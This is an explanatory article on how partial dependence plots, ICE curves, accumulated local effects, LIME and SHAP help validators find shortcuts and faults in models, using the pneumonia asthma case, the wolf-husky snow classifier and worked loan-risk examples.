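# SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and prototype explanations in model validation

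## What a validator asks of an explanation

SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and prototype explanations are methods for showing how a machine-learning model arrives at its predictions. Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence plots in 2001. LIME followed in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and researchers developed prototype methods over the same period, mostly for images. One of the main uses of these methods is model validation, an independent check that a model is sound and fit for its purpose before it goes into use. A bank validates a model that scores loan applications, and a hospital has the same reasons to validate one that reads X-rays. In both cases, the validator has to find out how often the model is right and what its predictions depend on.

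It is hard to establish what a model's predictions depend on when the model is a black box, meaning that nobody can follow the path from input to output by reading the model. A small decision tree is not a black box, because a reader can trace any prediction through its if-then rules. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, contrast such models with deep neural networks, which have so many parameters, interacting in such non-linear ways, that nobody can connect an output back to an understandable rule. A model can be a black box even if every parameter is open to inspection.

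A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour computed after training, without changing the model. Most post-hoc methods feed the model inputs and record its outputs. Each input consists of features, which may be the columns of a table, such as age or income, or the pixels and regions of an image.

### What validation consists of

US banks have had written guidance on model validation since 2011. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, describes validation under the headings of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To judge conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests the developers ran. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Monitoring continues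 while the model is in use. Those who challenge the model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need means the model is used before it is validated, sound practice is to consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

Explanations mainly help a validator check a model's conceptual soundness. A validator can evaluate the theory behind the equations of some models, but for others the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical.

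### Why accuracy on held-out data is not enough

Developers usually test a model's accuracy on held-out data, a random part of their data that they set aside before training. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on future data from the same source, but it does not show how the model gets its answers. A cue that happens to work in the training data will work just as well in the held-out data.

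*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion diagnosis network that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink was an excellent predictor. In use, the model would help make that judgment, so the ink might be missing.

The ink is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the situation the model is meant for. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the outcome that the core part lacks, but during deployment it adds none.

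Models can learn shortcuts very easily. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, although knees carry no sign of either. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, the networks used cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. Attempts to remove such cues had little success because the networks learned others.

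D'Amour and colleagues describe another difficulty, which arises even with ordinary data. They trained models repeatedly with the same code and data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The models had nearly equal held-out scores but behaved differently on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. A stress test might score the model separately for each subgroup, on images from a different camera, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of chest X-rays, warns that testing on data from another hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut can work there too.

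A large limitation of stress tests is that somebody has to think of them. A validator who suspects the ink can cover it up and see whether the prediction changes, without using an explanation method. Validators hope that explanation methods will point to the ink when nobody suspects it.

### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation is local if it accounts for one prediction and global if it accounts for the model's behaviour over many inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers who want to know why the bank turned them down. In practice validators use both, since an investigation often starts with a single strange prediction.

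A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as one feature is set to each of its values in turn. It is a global explanation, and it suits tabular data better than images because the horizontal axis needs a feature that is meaningful by itself, such as age, rather than a single pixel.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. It produces a short list of weighted features. It works on tabular data and on images, where the features are usually image regions.

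SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the gap between one prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction, among the features. Each feature's share is its attribution. SHAP applies to tables and images. Its explanations are local, but analysts often average the size of the attributions over many inputs to rank the features globally.

Prototype explanations use examples instead of the numbers or curves that the other methods produce. A prototype is a training example, or part of one, that is typical of a class or that the input resembles. Together, the prototypes of a class give a global explanation, and the match between a single input and a prototype gives a local one. Most of the work concerns images, but a row of a table can also be a prototype. Some networks calculate their predictions from the input's resemblance to prototypes, so the explanation is part of the model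 rather than post-hoc.

### What the model uses and what drives the outcome

Suppose an explanation of a credit model gives "income" a large attribution. One reader concludes that the model relies on income, and another that low income makes people default. The first conclusion is about the model and the second is about borrowers, so evidence for one may not support the other.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that an explanation can give credit to a feature the model does not use. They trained a linear model on US health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then calculated attributions with two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in features treated as unknown. Marginal SHAP fills them in independently of the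 known features and gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP fills them in based on the known features and gave body mass index some credit, because heavier people tend to have larger waists.

Conditional SHAP values can give credit to features that the model ignores, which Chen and colleagues do not regard as an error. They argue that the choice between conditional and marginal values depends on the purpose, and they tried both on two tasks. For loans from the LendingClub platform, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time, and watched the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking included features that the model ignores, and resetting those changes nothing. The second task used gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40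 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the model had used only a few genes from each correlated group and the conditional values spread credit to others in the group.

I don't think the gene result shows that conditional SHAP finds causes. The method spreads credit over a group of correlated genes, and only an experiment or outside causal knowledge can determine which of them affects the outcome.

 

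A validator first needs an answer about the model, then judges that answer against what people know about the world. An explanation can show that the network relies on ink, and any dermatologist can confirm that ink does not cause cancer. A feature can still be a good predictor without causing the outcome. For example, a high temperature does not cause an infection, but it is sensible to use it to predict one.

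### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful: if a model relies on ink marks in skin images, an explanation that highlights only the lesion would satisfy a dermatologist but mislead the validator. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet.

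Measuring the degree of faithfulness is harder than defining it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, suppose a model rejects anyone with a bankruptcy or a court judgment, and an applicant has both. The explanation "bankruptcy" passes the sufficiency test perfectly because bankruptcy alone leads to rejection, but it fails the comprehensiveness test completely because the court judgment alone does too. Both results are correct because the tests check different claims, so a validator has to decide which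 claim the explanation is supposed to support.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when something else changes, and the word has three senses:

- Rerun stability: the model and the input stay fixed, and someone runs the explanation method again.
- Stability to a changed input: the input changes slightly.
- Stability under retraining: the developers train the model again, and the method explains the new model's prediction for the same input.

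LIME and the general-purpose forms of SHAP rely on random sampling, so rerunning them can give different results. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this effect using 100 background rows, the data SHAP uses to fill in unknown features. For a neural network on a large credit data set, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller data sets, it stayed the same about 96% of the time. The attributions changed little, but when several features are nearly tied, a small change reorders them. On the small data sets, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, but on the large ones it caused less.

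Poor rerun stability is a defect of the method or the result of too little computation, since the model has not changed. Instability in the other two senses may reflect the model itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out that a rejected loan applicant will naturally assume that similar applicants get similar explanations, and that a model with a jagged decision boundary can break this assumption. A faithful explanation of such a model has to change abruptly where the model does. If retraining produces a model that relies on a different shortcut, the explanation should also change.

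Stability does not guarantee faithfulness either. When Hwang and colleagues also replaced the background rows with a few cluster averages, reruns agreed much better with one another, but on the large credit data set the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full background.

### Why correlated features matter

Features are correlated when their values tend to move together, so some combinations are rare or absent in the data. Many explanation methods change one feature and hold the others fixed, so they query the model on those combinations. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. A method that shuffles pregnancy status among the patients will query the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

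The model's prediction for a pregnant man depends on how that type of model extrapolates, because no training data constrained it. Held-out accuracy doesn't test such predictions, because the held-out data contain no pregnant men either. Partial dependence plots, LIME and marginal SHAP can all include these predictions in their calculations. For credit models, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) suggests giving strongly correlated features a joint attribution. Conditional SHAP avoids most of the impossible combinations, but it gives credit to features like the body mass index above.

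Correlation between features also makes explanations less stable under retraining. If two features carry almost the same information, one training run may rely on the first and the next run on the second. A ranking that puts one above the other must then either change between runs or misdescribe one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated in this way.

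However, queries on rare combinations are sometimes useful. These combinations still describe real people, and a model can perform badly for them with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

### A worked example with two features

This example can be calculated by hand. Loan applicants have two yes/no features, missed payments (A) and high debt (B). Half of the applicants have missed payments, half have high debt, and most applicants with one also have the other. Two models predict the risk of default.

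| Missed payments (A) | High debt (B) | Share of applicants | Plain model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The plain model uses missed payments and ignores debt. High debt is still a good guide to its predictions, because 90% of applicants with high debt also have missed payments. The faulty model differs only for the 5% of applicants who have missed payments and low debt, to whom it gives a risk of 90%. Among applicants with missed payments, high debt therefore lowers the faulty model's predicted risk.

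Suppose the plain model's risks are the true ones and the bank rejects anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 30%. Both models then reject the same people, so their decisions are equally accurate. A finer measure, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), is 0.170 for the plain model and 0.178 for the faulty one. In a held-out sample of 1,000 applicants, about 50 would belong to the mistreated group. Anyone who scored those 50 separately would see that the faulty model predicts 45 defaults among them, while about 25 occur.

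## Partial dependence plots and the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

Real models have had faults similar to those of the fictional loan model. In the mid-1990s, researchers including Rich Caruana tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its data sets.

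The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They had also trained a less accurate model made of if-then rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

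The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. Caruana and colleagues do not break down the deaths by treatment, so this explanation rests on their account of what the hospitals did.

The models were meant to help decide which patients to admit to hospital. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have recommended sending home asthmatics like those who had survived because of intensive care. Asthma was a shortcut that a held-out test would not have exposed, because the asthmatics in the held-out data had received the same intensive care.

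The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics. They worried because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could see and change.

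### Reading the effect from a model

The data set that Caruana and colleagues reanalysed covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. Its 46 features include medical history, laboratory results and findings from chest X-rays. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their main interest was in generalized additive models (GAMs), which give each feature its own curve and add up the values:

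risk score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

The score is on the log-odds scale, so one extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. An extended version, GA2M, adds terms for pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. The pneumonia model had 10 of these pairwise terms.

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 |
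| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 |
| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 |

The readable models were slightly more accurate than the black boxes. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set. The GA2M had 56 terms, and the one for asthma lowered the risk score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

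Researchers found the asthma effect by reading a rule, a logistic regression weight and later a GA2M term, not by explaining a black box. The case is good evidence for using readable models, but it does not show whether a partial dependence plot of the neural network would have revealed the same effect.

### How to compute a partial dependence plot

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence plots to interpret boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The method works for any model that accepts altered inputs. Call the model f and the feature of interest x, and let c₁ to cₙ be the values of all the other features in the n rows of a data set. The partial dependence at x is

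PD(x) = [f(x, c₁) + f(x, c₂) + … + f(x, cₙ)] / n

In practice the steps are:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, such as ages 20, 30, 40 and so on.
2. Set the feature to the first grid value in every row, and leave the other features as they are.
3. Run the model on the altered rows and average its predictions.
4. Repeat for each grid value and join the averages into a curve. A yes/no feature needs only two points.

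Friedman demonstrated partial dependence plots on a model that predicted income from 9,409 questionnaires filled in by shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The curve for age rose until the 45–54 group and then fell. In this model, the effect of one feature never depended on the value of another, so the curves described the model completely. When features interact, the curve is only an average of different effects, but Friedman thought it could still be a useful summary if the interactions were not too strong.

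A simpler method would average the predictions for the people who actually have each value. Friedman pointed out that these averages also reflect every correlated feature. In the worked example, the plain loan model's average prediction is 14% for applicants with low debt and 46% for those with high debt. But the partial dependence plot for debt is flat at 30%, which correctly shows that the model does not use debt.

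The choice of grid points also matters. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, the code for a normal or unmeasured rate, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. An evenly spaced grid would produce a smooth-looking curve across this gap, although the model had no data there.

### What the plot would have shown for asthma

Asthma is a yes/no feature, so its plot has two points: the average predicted risk if nobody had asthma and the average if everybody did. For logistic regression plotted on the log-odds scale, the difference between the two points is exactly the asthma weight. If the neural network had learned that asthmatics die less often, its plot would probably have fallen too, but perhaps only slightly. Asthma is likely to be correlated with wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the data, and a network can spread one effect over several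 such features. The asthma plot changes only asthma, so it would miss any part of the effect that the network had assigned to the other features.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, came close to running this test. They trained new neural networks on the pneumonia data and drew partial dependence plots, though they do not report one for asthma. The curves they show have the right general trend but are too smooth. They also added up the curves for all the features and used the sum as a substitute for the network. The sum ranked patients by risk almost as well as the network did (an AUC of 0.8215 against 0.8218). It reproduced the network's scores less accurately than additive models fitted directly to the network's outputs, with a typical error of 0.47 against 0.35. These results are encouraging for asthma,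 where the trend is what matters.

Tan and colleagues found a case where partial dependence did reveal something unexpected in a black box. They used credit data from a public competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO encouraged entrants to make their predictions move in a set direction for each of 16 features. Tan and colleagues' neural network did so for 15. The exception was the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account. The network's output was expected to fall as this number grew, but the partial dependence plot rose. They checked this by varying the feature for each applicant separately, and the output rose for 70% of them. The plot described the network correctly, but it could not show whether the network or the expected direction was wrong.

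Someone also has to recognise when a plot shows an effect in the wrong direction. Any doctor would question a plot showing asthma as protective, but few would have such firm expectations about the effect of blood sodium. The team on the original pneumonia project used readable models and still missed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain.

### The faulty loan model

The faulty model matches the plain one except that it assigns a 90% risk to the 5% of applicants with missed payments and low debt.

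The partial dependence for missed payments is the model's average prediction when every applicant's record is changed to show missed payments. The model then predicts 90% for the half of applicants with low debt and 50% for the other half, so the average is 70%. Among applicants who really have missed payments, only one in ten has low debt, so their average prediction is 54%.

| Feature and value | Average prediction for people with this value | Partial dependence |
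|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 10% | 10% |
| Missed payments | 54% | 70% |
| Low debt | 18% | 50% |
| High debt | 46% | 30% |

For debt, the two columns even move in opposite directions. From low to high debt, the average prediction in the data rises from 18% to 46%, while the partial dependence plot falls from 50% to 30%. The rare group causes this difference. When the method gives everyone low debt, it puts half of the applicants in a group that actually contains only 5% of them, so that group's 90% prediction gets half the weight in the average.

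High debt never raises this model's predicted risk, and it lowers the predicted risk of people with missed payments by 40 points. The falling curve is useful here because a credit officer who saw it would ask why debt makes borrowers look safer, and so find the fault that the averages in the data hide.

The same curve could also be a false alarm. Suppose half of the applicants had both missed payments and high debt, and the other half had neither. The model's 90% prediction for people with missed payments and low debt would then apply to no one, but both partial dependence plots would stay the same, because they depend on how common each feature is by itself and not on how often the two occur together. A validator therefore cannot tell from the plot whether a fault affects 50 people in every 1,000 or only a combination of features that no applicant has.

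### Individual conditional expectation curves

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each row, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, instead of averaging across rows. The average of all the ICE curves is the partial dependence plot.

The faulty loan model has only two distinct ICE curves for debt. Applicants without missed payments have a flat line at 10%, and those with missed payments have a line that falls from 90% to 50%. The plot shows that the strange effect applies to only half of the applicants, and colouring the lines by missed payments shows which half. Goldstein and colleagues also mark each person's actual position on their curve. On the falling line, one mark in ten would be at 90%, so a validator would know that the mistreated group exists. If there were no marks there, the 90% prediction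 would be extrapolation.

A flat partial dependence plot can hide large effects that cancel out in the average. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on data from a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but the ICE curves showed that switching treatment changed the predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction, which is clinically significant. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

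This finding describes the model and may not be true of patients. Goldstein and colleagues tested whether data without any interaction could produce similar curves. They created 19 artificial data sets in which the treatment effect was the same for everyone, retrained the model on each, and mixed the real plot in with the 19 others. A random guess would pick out the real plot only one time in 20, so if a viewer can identify it, chance is an unlikely explanation. The real plot, from the depression trial, was easy to identify.

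ICE curves use the same altered rows as partial dependence, including the unrealistic ones. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends both methods mainly for independent features. The marks at the observed values show where a curve leaves the data. In a neural network that predicted the quality of white wines, the curves for low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose, then turned upwards, but the upward part had no marks. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the network had probably carried over a trend from high-alcohol wines.

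### Accumulated local effects

With continuous features, analysts can often avoid unrealistic rows altogether. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and the number of rooms. Computing partial dependence at 200 square metres means setting every house to that size, including those with one room. Age and tenure pose the same problem in *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages in Portugal, because young workers cannot have decades of service. The study therefore supplements its partial dependence plots with accumulated local effects (ALE) plots.

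Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the ALE method, and a journal version with Zhu as co-author followed in 2020. For floor area, the steps are:

1. Divide the range of floor areas into intervals that contain about the same number of houses.
2. Take the houses in one interval, say 90 to 100 square metres. For each, compute the predicted price at 100 and at 90 square metres, keeping its real number of rooms, and subtract.
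3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the smallest interval to the largest, then shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

If z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on are the interval boundaries, the average difference in interval k is

Dₖ = average of [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] over the rows i in interval k

and for a value x in interval k, the curve is

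ALE(x) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ − constant

As the intervals get narrower, each difference approaches the model's slope for houses of that size, and the sum becomes an integral of the average slope.

Suppose the predicted price, in thousands, is 2 × floor area + 10 × rooms. For every house in the interval from 90 to 100 square metres, the prediction at 100 is 20 higher than the prediction at 90, because the rooms term cancels out. The ALE curve therefore rises by 2 per square metre, which is the correct effect of floor area. If larger houses have on average one more room for every 25 square metres, the average prediction in the data rises by 2.4 per square metre, because it includes the effect of the extra rooms.

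Partial dependence would also give 2 for this formula, which behaves the same way everywhere, but flexible models often don't. Apley simulated two closely correlated features and trained neural networks 50 times, each time on 200 new data points. The networks predicted about as well as the noise in the data allowed. Their ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were so far off that Apley considers them of little use for understanding those effects. The networks made similar predictions where there were data and different ones elsewhere. Each partial dependence curve correctly averaged its own network's outputs, but the errors arose because the inputs included regions without data.

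ALE also takes less computation, because it needs only two predictions per row, while partial dependence needs one for every grid value. With 50 grid values, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions.

### When accumulated local effects fail

*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes ALE plots as a way to estimate unbiased effects when features are correlated. This is true if the effects add up, but doubtful if the features interact. Apley gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂, where both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The partial dependence plot for x₁ is flat at zero. The ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1), which is U-shaped if ρ is positive, because x₂ then tends to have the same sign as x₁. Raising x₁ therefore tends to lower the output when x₁ is negative and raise it when x₁ is positive.

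Neither curve shows that the effect of x₁ changes sign with x₂. Apley doubts that single-feature effects mean much in such a case and recommends plotting the two features together. An ALE curve can also be hard to apply to an individual. The left end of the house-price curve is estimated from small houses and the right end from large ones, so if features interact, the total rise may not describe what would happen to any one house.

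ALE does not help with the loan example either. A yes/no feature has no small steps, so a single interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and contains every applicant. For debt, the average difference is 0 for the half without missed payments and −40 points for the other half, or −20 overall. Partial dependence gives the same 20-point fall, from 50% to 30%. The two plots differ only in vertical position and use the same unrealistic rows, as they would have for asthma.

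*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) turn ALE curves into importance scores to keep the altered rows close to real data. The scores are convenient when there are many features, but they show the size of an effect without its direction. A doctor would expect asthma to matter, so a high score for it would not have been alarming.

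### Sampling error

A curve computed from a limited number of rows is an estimate. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) separates the possible errors into four parts. The model may be systematically wrong or may change when retrained, and the computed curve may be systematically off or may vary with the choice of rows. This last error, the estimation variance, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for partial dependence, where n is the number of rows. For ALE it is closer to K/n, where K is the number of intervals, because each interval has only a share of the rows.

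Heiß and colleagues tested this on simulated data with known true effects. They used additive models and boosted trees, some well tuned and others deliberately overfitted to noise in the training data. They found no important bias from computing curves on the training data, even for the overfitted models. The number of rows mattered more, especially for ALE. For one feature of an overfitted boosted-tree model, the variance of the ALE curve was 0.10 with all 1,250 training rows and 0.60 with a held-out fifth of the data. For partial dependence, the variances were 0.23 and 0.24. The curves had 100 grid points, so each interval contained only two or three held-out rows.

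A validator can therefore reasonably compute these plots on the training data, although measuring accuracy that way would be a mistake. Heiß and colleagues also recommend cross-validation. They trained five models, each on four fifths of the data, computed each model's curve on the remaining fifth and averaged the curves. This reduced the variance most for overfitted models. The drawback for validation is that the averaged curve describes five models, and the bank or hospital will use only one. The simulations covered few features and two types of model, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere.

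A curve can have a small sampling error and still be untrustworthy. In the faulty loan model, the fall in the debt curve equals 40 points times the share of applicants with missed payments. With a random sample of 1,000 applicants, the estimate would usually be between 19 and 21 points. The estimate would be just as precise if nobody in the sample had both missed payments and low debt, because the model supplies the 90% prediction either way.

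### Why the plots do not suit images

None of these curves is informative for a single pixel. A table column has the same meaning in every row, but the pixel in row 80, column 112 may show ink in one skin photograph and healthy skin in another. A partial dependence plot would set that pixel to the same shade in every photograph and average the predictions, mixing unrelated changes. Changing one pixel also usually has little effect on the prediction, and it can create unrealistic images, such as a dark lesion with a bright dot in the middle. ALE would change the brightness in smaller steps, but the pixel would still have no consistent meaning.

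A partial dependence plot can make sense for a property of the whole image, such as brightness or the presence of ink, if someone can change that property realistically in every photograph. As with a stress test, the validator would have to think of varying the ink before the plot could show its effect.

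## LIME and the classifier that told wolves from huskies by snow

LIME avoids the problem with single pixels by explaining one image at a time and working with patches. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They deliberately built a bad model to test whether LIME's explanations help people notice that a model is bad.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through the early layers of Inception, an image network Google had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression to the output. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

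The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, which were wrong only for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the parts of the image behind each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student's answers mentioned snow or the background.

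| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but the task was much easier than a validator's. The experimenters had planted the fault, so they knew the correct answer. Snow is also easy to see, and the ten photographs included one misclassified wolf and one misclassified husky, which was enough for 12 students to suspect the snow without any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the improvement. Nobody saw explanations of a good classifier, so the drop in trust might partly be a general reaction to seeing how a model works.

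Another experiment in the same paper used a fault that nobody had planted. A text classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. It relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained it, held-out accuracy fell to 88.6%, but accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, although the other had higher held-out accuracy. A simpler method that removes words one at a time also helped them, but LIME helped more.

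### How LIME explains an image

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. Describe each copy by a list of ones (patch kept) and zeros (patch greyed out).
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class of interest, such as "wolf".
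4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original image.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, with heavily weighted copies counting for more.
6. Show the superpixels with the largest coefficients.

If greying out the snow makes the "wolf" probability fall, the snow gets a positive coefficient. Ribeiro and colleagues express the whole procedure as a search for the best simple model g:

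explanation(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, x is the input and πₓ stands for the weights. L measures how badly g reproduces f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear explanations,

L = sum over the copies z of πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros for copy z, and D is its distance from the original. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Ω rules out explanations with more than K features. In practice, LIME selects K features with Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits the linear model to those features alone.

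Greying out patches cannot explain every classification. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of a patch cannot account for the label.

### How LIME explains a row of a table

LIME alters images by greying out patches, but tables require another method. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse how the standard software alters numerical features. It divides each feature into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data. To make an altered copy of a row, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value within that bin. For each feature, the linear model receives only a one or a zero, with a one meaning that the copy is in the same bin as the original row. The explanation therefore describes the effect of ranges, for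 instance that an income between two given amounts lowers the predicted risk.

The software makes 5,000 copies by default. A copy's weight depends on how many of its features have moved to another bin, not how far they moved. Yes/no features need no bins, and LIME draws each of their values as often as it occurs in the training data.

### The faulty loan model

The faulty model gives a 50% risk to an applicant with missed payments and high debt. Half of all applicants have missed payments and half have high debt, so LIME produces the four possible combinations equally often.

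If all four combinations also get the same weight, the coefficients equal the differences in the partial dependence plots, which are 60 points for missed payments (70% minus 10%) and −20 points for high debt (30% minus 50%).

With a very narrow kernel, the copies that differ from the applicant in both features have almost no weight compared with those that differ in one. The linear model can then match the other three combinations exactly. Removing the missed payments lowers the prediction from 50% to 10%, so their coefficient is 40. Removing the high debt raises it from 50% to 90%, so the coefficient for debt is −40.

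Other kernel widths give results in between. If each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by r, the coefficients are (40 + 80r)/(1 + r) for missed payments and −40/(1 + r) for high debt.

| Weight left after one change (r) | Missed payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very wide kernel) | 60 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 53 | −27 |
| Close to 0 (very narrow kernel) | 40 | −40 |

Every row describes the same prediction by the same model, and the analyst picks a row by setting the kernel width. The width matters because the two features interact. For the plain model, which ignores debt, the coefficients are 40 and 0 at every width.

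At any kernel width, the negative coefficient for debt would alert a credit officer. But the result depends on which applicant the validator picks. For someone with no missed payments and low debt, a narrow kernel gives debt a coefficient of 0, because changing only their debt has no effect. A very wide kernel gives low debt a coefficient of 20, although debt plays no part in this person's prediction. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports the same problem in a simulation, where LIME with default settings gave weight to a feature that the model did not use for the cases being explained.

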